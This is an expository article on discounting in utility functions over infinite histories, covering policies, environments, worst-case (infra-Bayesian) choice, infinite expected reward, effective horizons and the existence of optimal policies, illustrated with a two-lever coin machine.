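# Discounting and infinite reward in utility functions over infinite histories

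## Histories, rewards and utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In textbook cases, such as a bet that is won or lost, the theory compares the possible final outcomes. An agent that acts forever has no final outcome, so the theory has to assign values to whole infinite histories, which record everything the agent does and observes. The usual method assigns a reward to every step and adds up the rewards, giving later ones less weight at a rate controlled by a single number, the discount parameter. The effect of this parameter, including when a reward can be infinite, depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

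### Histories, policies and environments

Suppose that every day an agent pulls one of two levers on a machine, which then drops either a coin or nothing. (*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) uses a larger version with a bird and three levers that may release seeds.) The pull is the agent's action, and the coin or its absence is the observation. A finite history lists the actions and observations so far, such as (lever 2, coin), (lever 2, nothing), (lever 1, coin). Each day has four possible action-observation pairs, so there are 4³ = 64 three-day histories. An infinite history continues forever. There are uncountably many infinite histories, meaning that even an infinite list could not contain them all.

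A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every finite history, including the empty one before the first day. Two examples are "always pull lever 2" and "start with lever 2, stay with a lever after a coin, switch after nothing". A policy gives an action even for histories that never occur, which are most of them.

An environment gives the probabilities of the next observation after every finite history and action. In the simplest environments, the past makes no difference. Let environment A be the one in which lever 1 pays with probability 0.3 and lever 2 with probability 0.4 every day. Other environments have a memory. Gelb mentions a lever that pays for certain if it was not the last one used, and half the time otherwise. Under this definition, the probabilities can depend on what the agent has actually done, but not on what it would have done after some other history.

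A policy and an environment together give every finite history a probability. Under the stay-or-switch policy in environment A, the three-day history above requires lever 2 to pay (0.4), then lever 2 to fail (0.6), then lever 1 to pay (0.3), so its probability is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072. A history in which the agent abandons a lever that has just paid has probability zero, since the policy rules it out. If the policy chooses at random, the product also includes the probability of each choice.

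In environment A, each infinite history has probability zero, because its probability would be a product of infinitely many factors no greater than 0.7. The useful probabilities are those of sets of infinite histories. For example, the set of all infinite histories that begin with the three days above has probability 0.072. Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result in measure theory, guarantees that exactly one probability distribution over infinite histories agrees with the probabilities of all sets defined by a finite beginning in this way. So two rules that each concern only the next step are enough to determine the probability of events such as "lever 1 pays infinitely often".

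### Reward and utility

A reward function assigns a number to each finite history, between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. For the levers, the obvious choice is 1 if today's pull produced a coin and 0 if it did not. A reward may also depend on the whole past. For example, a coin might earn a reward only if the previous day's pull produced none.

A reward function applied along an infinite history produces an infinite sequence of numbers, such as 1, 0, 1, 1, .... This sequence does not by itself determine how much an agent values the history. For example, suppose one history has a coin on each of the first ten days and none afterwards, while another has no coins for ten days and then one every day. An impatient agent prefers the first history and a patient agent prefers the second, even though both can have the same reward function.

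A utility function assigns one number to each whole infinite history. One way to get this number is to discount the rewards and add them up. Some utility functions don't depend on rewards at all, such as the one that equals 1 if lever 1 pays infinitely often and 0 otherwise. No finite part of the history determines that value.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards over a very broad class of possible environments. The paper replaces this sum with a general utility function on histories, so the environment no longer needs to supply rewards.

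The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, gives conditions under which this holds. It states five axioms on preferences over histories and gives an algorithm that constructs rewards from any preferences that satisfy them. The result covers discounted rewards, average rewards and plain totals over episodes that end. It supports using rewards for goals that meet the axioms, and someone who starts from a reward function has already assumed that their goal does.

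Since the agent does not know which history it will get, it compares policies by expected utility, the average of the utility function over all infinite histories, weighted by their probabilities under the policy and the environment. Suppose utility is 1 if at least one coin drops in the first two days and 0 otherwise. In environment A, "always lever 2" gets utility 0 only if the lever fails on both days, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The expected utility of "always lever 1" is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

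For any utility function that is never negative, there is a formula that shows when this average is finite:

expected utility = ∫₀^∞ P(U ≥ b) db

Here P(U ≥ b) is the probability that the utility U of the history is at least b. If utility never exceeds 1, the integrand is zero beyond b = 1 and the integral is at most 1. If utility has no upper limit, the integral is still defined but, as Wyeth and Hutter note, it may be infinite.

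### The worst-case rule

So far the agent has known its environment. Now suppose it knows only that the machine is either A or a second environment, B. In B, lever 1 gives a reward with probability 0.7, and lever 2 still gives one with probability 0.4. A and B are two corner cases from an experiment by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, where the probability can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 for lever 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for lever 2.

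| Policy | Environment A | Environment B | Worst case | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lever 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Always lever 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each entry in the table is the expected reward on any one day. It is also the expected utility for any daily weights that add up to 1, so the entries don't depend on how patient the agent is.

An agent that thinks A and B equally likely averages across each row and pulls lever 1. The worst-case rule uses no probabilities for A and B. It takes the lowest entry in each row and then the policy whose lowest entry is highest:

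choose the policy π that maximises min over e of E[U | π, e]

where e ranges over the set of environments and E[U | π, e] is the expected utility of π in e. The rule picks lever 2. Cleverer policies do not change the answer. An agent could try lever 1 for a while and keep to it if it paid well, which would be a fine plan in B. In A, though, every pull of lever 1 gives up 0.1 of expected reward, and the worst case drops below 0.4.

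Writers in this field often call the chooser of the environment "Murphy", after the law that whatever can go wrong will. The name is only a label for the "min" in the formula and doesn't imply that anyone is hostile to the agent. If the real environment is not the worst one, the agent does at least as well as the minimum. The formula takes the minimum after the policy is chosen, which matters a great deal later on. The worst environment can therefore change with the policy, even though each environment in the set reacts only to actions. In the table, the worst environment for "always lever 1" is A, while for "always lever 2" the two environments tie.

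One reason to give up averaging is that it can lose money, as in an example from Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). Two yes-or-no questions each have an even chance of "yes". An opponent, Omega, picks which one to ask, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning 1.10 dollars if right and losing 1 dollar if wrong. An agent that gives the chosen question an even chance of "yes" will accept the bet. But it has only one chance in four of being right about both questions, and whenever it is wrong about either, Omega can ask that one. It then loses three times in four, for an average of 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars a round. An agent that considers the worst case over every way Omega might pick the question refuses to bet, because the worst case is negative for each bet and zero for refusing.

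Aryal and colleagues tested when caution helps and when it hurts in another experiment with two levers. Some worlds were risky, meaning that the lever that usually gave the higher reward also had some chance of giving −1000. They scored agents by regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have received with full knowledge of the world and the reward the agent received. When 99% of worlds were risky, an agent that initially assumed 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610, compared with about 10 for an agent that used the worst case over safe and risky worlds. When only 1% of worlds were risky, an agent that correctly assumed this had a median regret of 0.4, compared with about 40 for the worst-case agent. Whether the worst-case rule does better depends on how far the agent can trust its probabilities, and it may have no way to check them.

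The minimum can also appear in a value function that was not designed to be cautious. Some of the hypotheses in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions after finitely many steps and leave part of the probability unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter show that assigning the missing probability to the worst possible continuation gives the standard discounted value, provided that rewards are never negative and can be zero. The worst continuation then gives zero reward at every step, which adds nothing to the sum.

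Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel built around the worst-case rule. They began publishing it in August 2020, with Appel writing as "Diffractor" (Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*). They start from the premise that the world contains the agent and other things at least as complex, so the agent cannot expect any of its hypotheses to describe the world exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of environments that share some property, and the agent values a policy under that hypothesis by its worst case in the set. The agent can still give ordinary probabilities to different hypotheses and learn which of them hold, so it does not assume the worst about everything. The theory's results about learning use the discounted sum of rewards as the utility function. The theory also includes Nirvana, a special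 outcome that the agent reaches if it contradicts a prediction of its own policy. Diffractor and Vanessa offer two versions, one worth infinite reward and one worth a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

### Where infinity comes in

"Infinite reward" can thus mean several things, and a remedy for one may not work for another. In the mildest case, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total is infinite only because there are infinitely many steps. For example, a coin every day and a coin every second day both give an infinite total, so we cannot rank the two histories by their totals. Weights that shrink quickly enough make both totals finite and rank the daily coin higher.

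Even if every possible reward is finite, the expected reward over a single day can be infinite when the rewards have no common upper limit. For example, the machine might run for one day and pay 2 coins with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize contributes exactly 1 coin to the expected reward, and there are infinitely many of them, so the expectation is infinite. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this because all the reward comes on the first day.

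If a single outcome has infinite value, any positive probability of reaching it makes expected utility infinite, so a policy that reaches it half the time ties with one that reaches it once in a million tries. Delay makes no difference, since any positive discount weight times infinity is infinity. For an agent that averages, the outcome therefore outweighs every other consideration. Under the worst-case rule, it has nearly the opposite effect. The minimum of infinity and a finite number is the finite number, so an environment that gives a policy any chance of the infinite outcome does not affect that policy's worst case, as long as the set holds another environment where the policy's value is finite.

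## Why a sum of rewards needs a discount parameter

### What goes wrong with a plain total

The simplest way to value an infinite history is to add up its rewards without weighting them. But a reward of 1 forever and a reward of 1/2 forever then both have an infinite total, even though the first is better at every step. *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) poses the same puzzle by comparing two units of value at each time with one unit at each time. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, trace the problem to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Economists took it up in the 1960s, and philosophers later rediscovered it independently.

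Lowering the probability of an infinite total doesn't lower the expected total either, as long as the probability stays positive. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step forever with probability 1%, and a reward of 0 at every step otherwise. Its expected total is 0.01 × ∞ = ∞, the same as if the rewards of 1 were certain. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* discusses this difficulty for Pascal's Wager, the argument that a chance of infinite reward from God makes belief the rational choice. Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expectation as believing. In the agent's case, unlike Pascal's, no single reward exceeds 1 and the total is infinite only because of how the rewards are added, so adding them differently can make the total finite.

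For the two-lever machine, the plain total can't rank the policies. In environment A, even the worse lever pays 0.3 coins a day on average, so every policy has an infinite expected total, and "always pull the worse lever" ties with every other policy. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) note more generally in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that when totals have no bound, any policy could look arbitrarily good or bad if it ran for long enough.

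If some rewards are negative, the total may not exist. When the rewards are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Grouping the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ... gives 0, but grouping them as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + ... gives 1. Lauwers and Vallentyne conclude that this series has no sum. Expected totals can also fail to exist. If an agent has an even chance of getting +1 forever or −1 forever, its expected total is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

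The plain total works for some problems. Boutilier and colleagues describe tasks in which the agent gets a reward on reaching a goal and nothing happens afterwards. If the agent is certain to be able to reach the goal, the total is bounded, even without a fixed deadline. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) studies plain totals over infinite histories and needs an extra assumption to keep them bounded, because a limit on each reward is not enough. The assumption holds automatically when each attempt ends with a single finite reward, as in much of the training of language models, but not when a machine pays coins forever.

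### The discounted sum

The usual remedy is to give later rewards less weight. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, introduces discounting for just this reason, as a way round the possible divergence of the sum. The version that Kosoy and Appel use in infra-Bayesianism is

U_γ(h) = (1−γ) Σ γ^n r(h:n), with n running from 0 to infinity

Here h is an infinite history, and h:n is its first n actions and observations. The reward function r assigns h:n a number between 0 and 1. The discount parameter γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and γ^n scales down the reward at step n. With γ = 0.9, the values of γ^n start at 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, fall to about 0.35 by step 10, and are below 0.00003 by step 100.

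To see that U_γ always lies between 0 and 1, first add up the powers alone. Let S be the sum of the first N of them:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + ... + γ^(N−1)

Multiplying by γ moves every term one place along:

γS = γ + γ² + ... + γ^N

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels every term except 1 and γ^N, so (1−γ)S = 1 − γ^N. Since γ is less than 1, γ^N goes to 0 as N grows, and the infinite sum of the powers is 1/(1−γ). Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so each term γ^n r(h:n) lies between 0 and γ^n. The running total of these terms never decreases and never exceeds 1/(1−γ), so it converges to a number between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Multiplying that number by 1−γ gives a number between 0 and 1.

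The same calculation shows that a constant reward of c has utility c. So a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, a reward of 1/2 forever is worth 1/2, and a 1% chance of 1 forever (with 0 forever otherwise) is worth 0.01. These values break all the ties in the first two examples.

The formula also gives a value to the alternating rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, .... That value is (1−γ)/(1+γ), or about 0.053 at γ = 0.9. If the sequence starts with −1 instead, the value is about −0.053, so the agent slightly prefers to get the reward of 1 first. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the discounted sum converges absolutely when rewards are bounded. It would therefore still converge if every term were made positive, so regrouping the weighted terms no longer changes the answer. The bound matters because rewards that grow fast enough can make the sum diverge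 even though the weights shrink.

### Step 0 and the empty history

At n = 0, the beginning h:0 is the empty history, with no actions or observations. Every infinite history shares this beginning, so its reward is the same whatever the agent does. For the levers, we might set it to 0, since no coin has dropped yet.

If γ = 0, only the n = 0 term remains, with weight 1 (using the usual convention that 0⁰ = 1). Every infinite history then has the same utility, the reward of the empty history, so the agent is indifferent between all policies.

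This differs from what textbooks say about a discount parameter of 0. They usually start the sum with the reward that follows the first action, and an agent with γ = 0 then cares about that reward and nothing else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts its sum there and describes an agent with γ close to zero as short-sighted. To compare the two conventions, write V_γ(h) for the textbook sum multiplied by 1−γ. Then

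U_γ(h) = (1−γ) r(empty history) + γ V_γ(h)

The first part is the same for all histories. For any γ above 0, the second part is a positive multiple of V_γ, so the two conventions rank all histories and all policies the same way. They differ only at γ = 0, where the multiple is 0.

The equation also shows that the agent can influence only a share γ of the total weight. If the empty history has reward 0, receiving a coin every day from the first day on has utility γ rather than 1. The difference is negligible for a patient agent.

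### What the factor 1−γ does

The factor 1−γ turns a weighted total into a weighted average, because the weights (1−γ)γ^n add up to 1. At γ = 0.9, the first three weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same weights to the probability of being in a given state at each step, and describes the result as the discounted fraction of time the agent spends in that state. For the levers, U_γ is likewise the discounted fraction of steps with a coin.

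Boutilier and colleagues point out that discounting also suits a process that ends at each step with probability 1−γ, such as a robot that can break down. The robot is still running at step n with probability γ^n, so the discounted sum without the factor 1−γ is the expected total reward before it breaks down. It runs for 1/(1−γ) steps on average, or 10 steps at γ = 0.9, so multiplying the sum by 1−γ divides it by the expected number of steps.

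For a fixed γ, the factor 1−γ does not affect any choice. It multiplies the utility of every history by the same positive number, which does not change their ranking. The ranking by expected utility also stays the same, because an average of scaled numbers is the scaled average. So does the ranking by worst-case utility, because the lowest of several numbers remains the lowest when all of them are multiplied by 1−γ. More generally, preferences determine a utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* restates this fact from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

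Boutilier and colleagues leave out the factor 1−γ. In their example, an office robot gets a reward of 10 in any state where it has no mail to collect or deliver, and loses 1 for each action other than staying put. With γ = 0.9, the six stages of one delivery contribute about 12.2, and the whole infinite history has a value below 66. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing that the highest possible value is 10/(1−0.9) = 100. Including the factor changes them to about 1.22 and 6.6, and the highest possible value to 10, which is the largest reward the robot can get in one step. The robot should act the same way with or without the factor.

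The factor 1 − γ does matter when we compare different values of γ. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, while with it the value is 1 in all three cases. We can also compare an agent that misses one coin on the first day with one that loses a tenth of a coin every day from the first day on.

| Loss | Without the factor, γ = 0.9 | Without the factor, γ = 0.99 | With the factor, γ = 0.9 | With the factor, γ = 0.99 |
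|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin on the first day | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A tenth of a coin every day | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the factor, a one-off loss shrinks as the agent becomes more patient, while a permanent loss stays the same size. The factor would also affect choices if someone added a bonus outside the sum, say 0.5 for histories with a certain property. It would scale the rewards but not the bonus, which would change how many coins the bonus is worth.

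Restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 is also harmless, as long as all rewards lie between some fixed bounds. Leike observes that multiplying every reward by a positive number c and adding a constant d leaves the best policies unchanged. In the formula above, this turns U_γ into c·U_γ + d, because the weights add up to 1. For example, halving rewards between −1 and 1 and then adding 1/2 brings them into the standard range. This does not work for a plain total, because adding 1/2 to every reward raises the total of a history with ten coins and then nothing from 10 to infinity.

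### A reward function is only a template

A utility function with a known reward function but no specified γ is, as Kosoy and Appel describe it, a kind of template. The formula gives a number for an infinite history only once we fill in γ, and different values of γ produce different utility functions.

In the lever example, history A has a coin on each of the first ten days and none afterwards, and history B has no coins for ten days and then one every day. (These labels are unrelated to environments A and B.) For simplicity, we use the textbook count here, in which the first day is step 0. History A then gives a reward of 1 at steps 0 to 9 and 0 afterwards, and history B gives 0 at steps 0 to 9 and 1 afterwards.

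From the geometric series, the first ten weights add up to 1 − γ^10, so

U(A) = 1 − γ^10 and U(B) = γ^10

The two values always add up to 1 because each day's coin appears in exactly one of the histories. They are equal when γ^10 = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.933. The agent prefers A when γ is lower than this and B when it is higher.

| γ | U(A) | U(B) | Better history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | A |
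| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.349 | A |
| 0.933 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.904 | B |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.990 | B |

Counting the empty history as step 0 with no reward would multiply both values in each row by γ, so the same history would still be better.

A plain total would have ranked B above A, since A has a total of 10 and B an infinite one. Discounting reverses this ranking for some values of γ, and for any γ below 1 if the delay is long enough. If the ten days are replaced by d days, the agent prefers the early coins whenever γ^d is below 1/2. This happens from d = 7 on at γ = 0.9, and from d = 69 on at γ = 0.99. So even the fairly patient agent with γ = 0.99 prefers 69 days of coins followed by nothing forever to 69 empty days followed by a coin every day forever.

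We can also infer γ from an agent's choice between a sure coin on the second day and a coin on the first day with probability p, with no other coins in either case. The sure coin has utility (1−γ)γ and the chance of the earlier coin has utility (1−γ)p, so the agent is indifferent when p = γ. If γ is 0.9, a 90% chance of a coin on the first day is exactly as good as a sure coin on the second.

So γ belongs to what the agent wants. The construction in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* supports this, because the agent's preferences fix a discount along with the rewards. A rule for adding one more step t to the front of a history h links the two:

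u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

The preferences determine the rewards up to a positive scale, and γ(t) is the discount in the last of the paper's five axioms. Under that axiom, roughly, putting step t in front of two histories shrinks the difference in their values by the factor γ(t). In the theorem, this factor can vary with the action and observation at that step. If it is always the same number γ, applying the rule repeatedly gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

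*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* also distinguishes γ from the length of a time step, which engineers might confuse with it. The discount parameter is part of the objective, whereas the step length is a fact about the hardware. But the step length affects how much γ discounts rewards over a given period. A robot that acts once a second with γ = 0.9 discounts a reward one second away by 10%. If it acts ten times a second with the same γ, that reward is ten steps away and loses about 65% of its weight. To keep the robot's preferences the same, we would have to raise γ to about 0.9895, the tenth root of 0.9.

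### Two jobs for one number

Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* says that the discount parameter both makes the total finite and determines how farsighted the agent's strategies are. Gelb uses losses instead of rewards, but the formula has the same form.

Making totals finite puts almost no constraint on γ. The proof above used only that γ is less than 1, so 0.5, 0.99 and 0.999999 all give every history a finite value. But we can't choose among these values arbitrarily, because the choice can change which history is preferred. In the table for histories A and B, the preferred history changes from A to B as γ rises.

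An agent might also discount because it wants its coins early, even if the machine runs for only 20 days and the total is finite without discounting. Boutilier and colleagues note that people sometimes use discounting for problems with a fixed end.

Equal positive weights on the steps of an infinite history add up to infinity, and equal weights of zero ignore every reward. Any fixed positive weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero, so some later steps must count for less than some earlier ones. A finite total therefore requires some impatience, but it doesn't determine how much. Averaging rewards over ever longer stretches of time avoids favouring early steps, but such an average is not a sum with fixed weights, and it has its own problems.

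The need for a finite total doesn't favor any particular value of γ, so the choice of value needs another reason. Gelb says a bird collecting seeds might discount because it gets hungry if it has too few seeds in the short term and because it doesn't know when it will die. With a low γ, though, a famished bird may settle for the first lever that looks good and never find a better one. Boutilier and colleagues add the economic reason that an agent can invest what it earns early, but warn that one should check whether discounting is appropriate at all. Some of these reasons determine the value of γ. For example, if the machine has a 1% chance of breaking down each day and the agent wants as many coins as possible before then, γ should be 0.99.

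Discounting is risky when a task has a true cost that the discount can distort. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns that discounting can be dangerous in robotics for this reason, though a careful choice of the parameter could prevent this. Suppose a robot can incur a cost of 10 to reach its goal now, with no further costs, or wait any number of steps at a cost of 1 each. The undiscounted total correctly favors going to the goal, since waiting forever has infinite cost. With discounting, and without the factor 1−γ, waiting forever costs 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.8 that is only 5, so the robot never goes to its goal. At γ = 0.95 it is 20, so the robot goes immediately. The robot's choice changes at γ = 0.9, a value that depends entirely on the costs in this task.

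## What discounting secures beyond a finite total

A finite total gives every infinite history a value, but it does not guarantee that a best policy exists. The values of the available policies might approach an upper limit that none of them reaches. Discounting rules this out when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, because it limits how much the distant future can affect a policy's value.

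### How much weight remains

The weights in U_γ from step n onward are the weights from step 0 onward, each multiplied by γ^n. Since all the weights add up to 1, the weights from step n onward add up to γ^n. At γ = 0.9, the rewards from step 10 onward carry about 35% of the total weight.

The effective horizon is the number of steps after which only a chosen small share ε of the weight remains. To find it, we need the smallest n with γ^n ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives n log γ ≤ log ε. Since log γ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

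n ≥ log ε / log γ

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is (−4.605)/(−0.1054) ≈ 43.7, so the effective horizon is 44 steps. At γ = 0.99 it is 459.

| γ | Steps until half the weight remains | Steps until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

The choice of ε is a convention, and Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses one half. The 7 and 69 steps in that column are also the delays at which the agent began to prefer early coins to an endless later supply. For any choice of ε, some tasks need a longer horizon than a given γ provides. For example, Hutter notes that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

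An agent loses little utility by ignoring everything beyond its effective horizon. If it picks the policy with the highest expected discounted reward over the steps before n, its utility is at most γ^n below the best possible, because later rewards cannot add more than that. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses this to show that an agent can follow a best policy up to the horizon, then repeat one fixed action forever, and still come within ε of the best value.

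The loss is small compared with the highest possible utility of 1, but it may be all the utility the agent could have got. Suppose pulling lever 2 on the first day produces a coin every day from day 501 on, and nothing else produces coins. At γ = 0.99 those coins are worth about 0.0065 in total. An agent that plans only 459 steps ahead has no reason to pull lever 2.

### Histories that agree for a long time

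Suppose two histories first differ on day t. Their rewards are the same at every step before t. From step t on, the rewards can differ by at most 1 at each step, and these steps have a total weight of γ^t. Therefore

|U_γ(h) − U_γ(h′)| ≤ γ^t

Two histories that agree before step t have utilities exactly γ^t apart if one has a reward of 1 at every step from t on and the other has 0. At γ = 0.9, histories that agree for the first 43 days have utilities less than 0.01 apart, however different they are afterwards.

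This makes U_γ continuous, meaning that for any tolerance above zero, there is a number n such that any two histories that agree for the first n days have utilities within that tolerance. The utility function that equals 1 if lever 1 pays infinitely often and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because two histories can differ in utility by 1 no matter how many days they agree for at the start.

Kosoy and Appel also use γ to define a distance between histories: two histories that first differ at step t are γ^t apart. If γ has the same value in the distance and the utility, then by the inequality above, the difference in utility never exceeds the distance. But the two values don't have to match. The distance only specifies which histories count as close, so any base between 0 and 1 would work. Changing this base doesn't affect the agent's preferences, unlike changing γ in the utility. With 0.5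 in the distance and 0.99 in the utility, two histories that first differ on day 10 are about 0.001 apart, while their utilities can differ by as much as 0.904. Both numbers shrink to zero as t grows, which is enough for continuity. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a similar distance between policies using powers of 1/e, whatever the agent's discount.

### Why a best policy exists

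Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* outlines the standard proof that a best policy exists. The set of policies is compact, and expected discounted utility is a continuous function of the policy. A continuous function on a compact set always reaches its maximum.

A set is compact, in the sense needed here, if every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The set of numbers below 1 is not compact, since every subsequence of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ... converges to 1, which is not in the set. The set also has no largest member.

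A sequence of policies that do not choose at random converges to a limit policy if, after each finite history, the policies in the sequence eventually all choose the same action as the limit. These policies form a compact set because every infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges. For the two-lever machine, there are only two possible first actions, so infinitely many policies in any such sequence share one of them. There are four possible histories after one day and two actions after each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 ways to act on day 2, so infinitely many of those policies also agree about day 2. Repeating this for every later day gives an infinite batch of policies for each day, each contained in the one before. Choosing one policy from the first batch, a later one in the sequence from the second batch, and so on gives a subsequence that converges to the policy defined by the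 actions the batches agree on.

This argument works only if there are finitely many possible actions and observations. If an agent could name any whole number k on the first day and receive a reward of k/(k+1), it would have no best choice at any γ above 0, because a larger number would always earn a larger reward.

The second fact follows from the discount weight remaining from day t onward. If two policies choose the same actions after every possible history before day t, they give the same probabilities to everything before that day. Their expected rewards up to then are therefore equal, and their expected utilities differ by at most γ^t. As policies converge, they agree for longer and longer, so their expected utilities converge too.

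Policies that choose at random need a little more care, because their probabilities may approach those of the limit without ever equalling them. Gelb gives the details in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). The idea is to cut the utility off after N steps and split the difference between a policy in the sequence and the limit policy into three parts:

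- the reward that the cut-off removes for the policy in the sequence
- the difference between the two policies over the first N steps
- the reward that the cut-off removes for the limit policy.

The first and last parts are small when N is large enough. With N fixed, the middle part depends on the action probabilities after only finitely many histories, and it shrinks to zero as those probabilities converge. Grand-Clément shortens the argument by noting that the same bound on the removed reward holds for every policy.

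Let v be the smallest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach v. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a policy π*, and by continuity the expected utility of π* is v, so π* is a best policy. Gelb adds that a best policy need not use randomness when the environment is known. A random policy's expected utility is an average over the expected utilities of deterministic policies, so at least one of those policies does at least as well.

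The result carries over to the worst-case rule. If two policies agree before day t, their expected utilities differ by at most γ^t in every environment of the set, so their worst cases also differ by at most γ^t. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025) uses the same kind of agreement up to a given time in its proof for sets of environments. Grand-Clément shows that a best worst-case policy exists even when the set has no worst environment. For example, if lever 1 might pay with any probability strictly above 0.3, no environment is the worst for an agent that always pulls it. The agent can still compare policies by the greatest lower bound of each policy's expected utility across the set.

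Under the worst-case rule, however, the best policy may need both memory and randomness. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, one lever always gives a reward, the other never does, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With the first day counted as step 0 and γ = 0.9, a policy that ignores the past can guarantee at most 0.5, by choosing at random every day. Starting with a fixed lever and switching if it fails guarantees 0.9. Choosing at random on the first day, and then keeping to the lever that gives the reward, guarantees 0.95.

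### The postponement problem

Without discounting, there may be no best policy even when the total reward is finite. Suppose an agent can act once, at a step of its choice. Acting at step k gives a reward of k/(k+1), and every other step gives nothing, so the total is never more than 1. Acting at step 1 gives 1/2, and acting at step 2 gives 2/3. Acting one step later always gives more, but an agent that always waits gets 0.

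The set of policies is still compact here, so the value function must be discontinuous. The policies "act at step 1", "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on agree with "never act" for more and more steps, so they converge to it. Their values approach 1, but the value of "never act" is 0. The agent can rank any two of these policies and still have no best one. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves more generally that a ranking of probability distributions over outcomes can be complete and transitive and still leave no optimal policy.

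Hutter gives nearly the same example for an agent that maximises its average reward over a lifetime of m steps. Its best plan is to act at the last step. As m grows, that step moves later without limit, so an agent with an infinite lifetime never acts, although it could have had a reward arbitrarily close to 1. Hutter remarks that immortal agents are lazy. The agent keeps delaying because each delay is better than acting now, not because it prefers idleness, but delaying forever forfeits the reward.

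With discounting, acting at step k is worth (1−γ)γ^k · k/(k+1). Waiting from step k to step k+1 is an improvement when

γ(k+1)/(k+2) > k/(k+1)

Multiplying out gives γ(k+1)² > k(k+2). The right-hand side equals (k+1)² − 1, so the condition becomes (1−γ)(k+1)² < 1, or

k + 1 < 1/√(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is about 3.16, so waiting is better than acting at steps 1 and 2, and step 3 is the best step to act. At γ = 0.99 it is exactly 10, so waiting is better through step 8, and steps 9 and 10 tie for best. The table leaves out the factor 1−γ, which does not affect the order within a column.

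| Step at which the agent acts | No discounting | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.540 | 0.653 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.547 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.525 | 0.768 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.349 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.317 | 0.822 |
| 11 | 0.917 | 0.288 | 0.821 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.00003 | 0.362 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents act long before their effective horizons of 44 and 459 steps. The gain from waiting falls from 1/6 at step 1 to about 0.008 at step 10, while discounting reduces the reward by the same proportion at every step.

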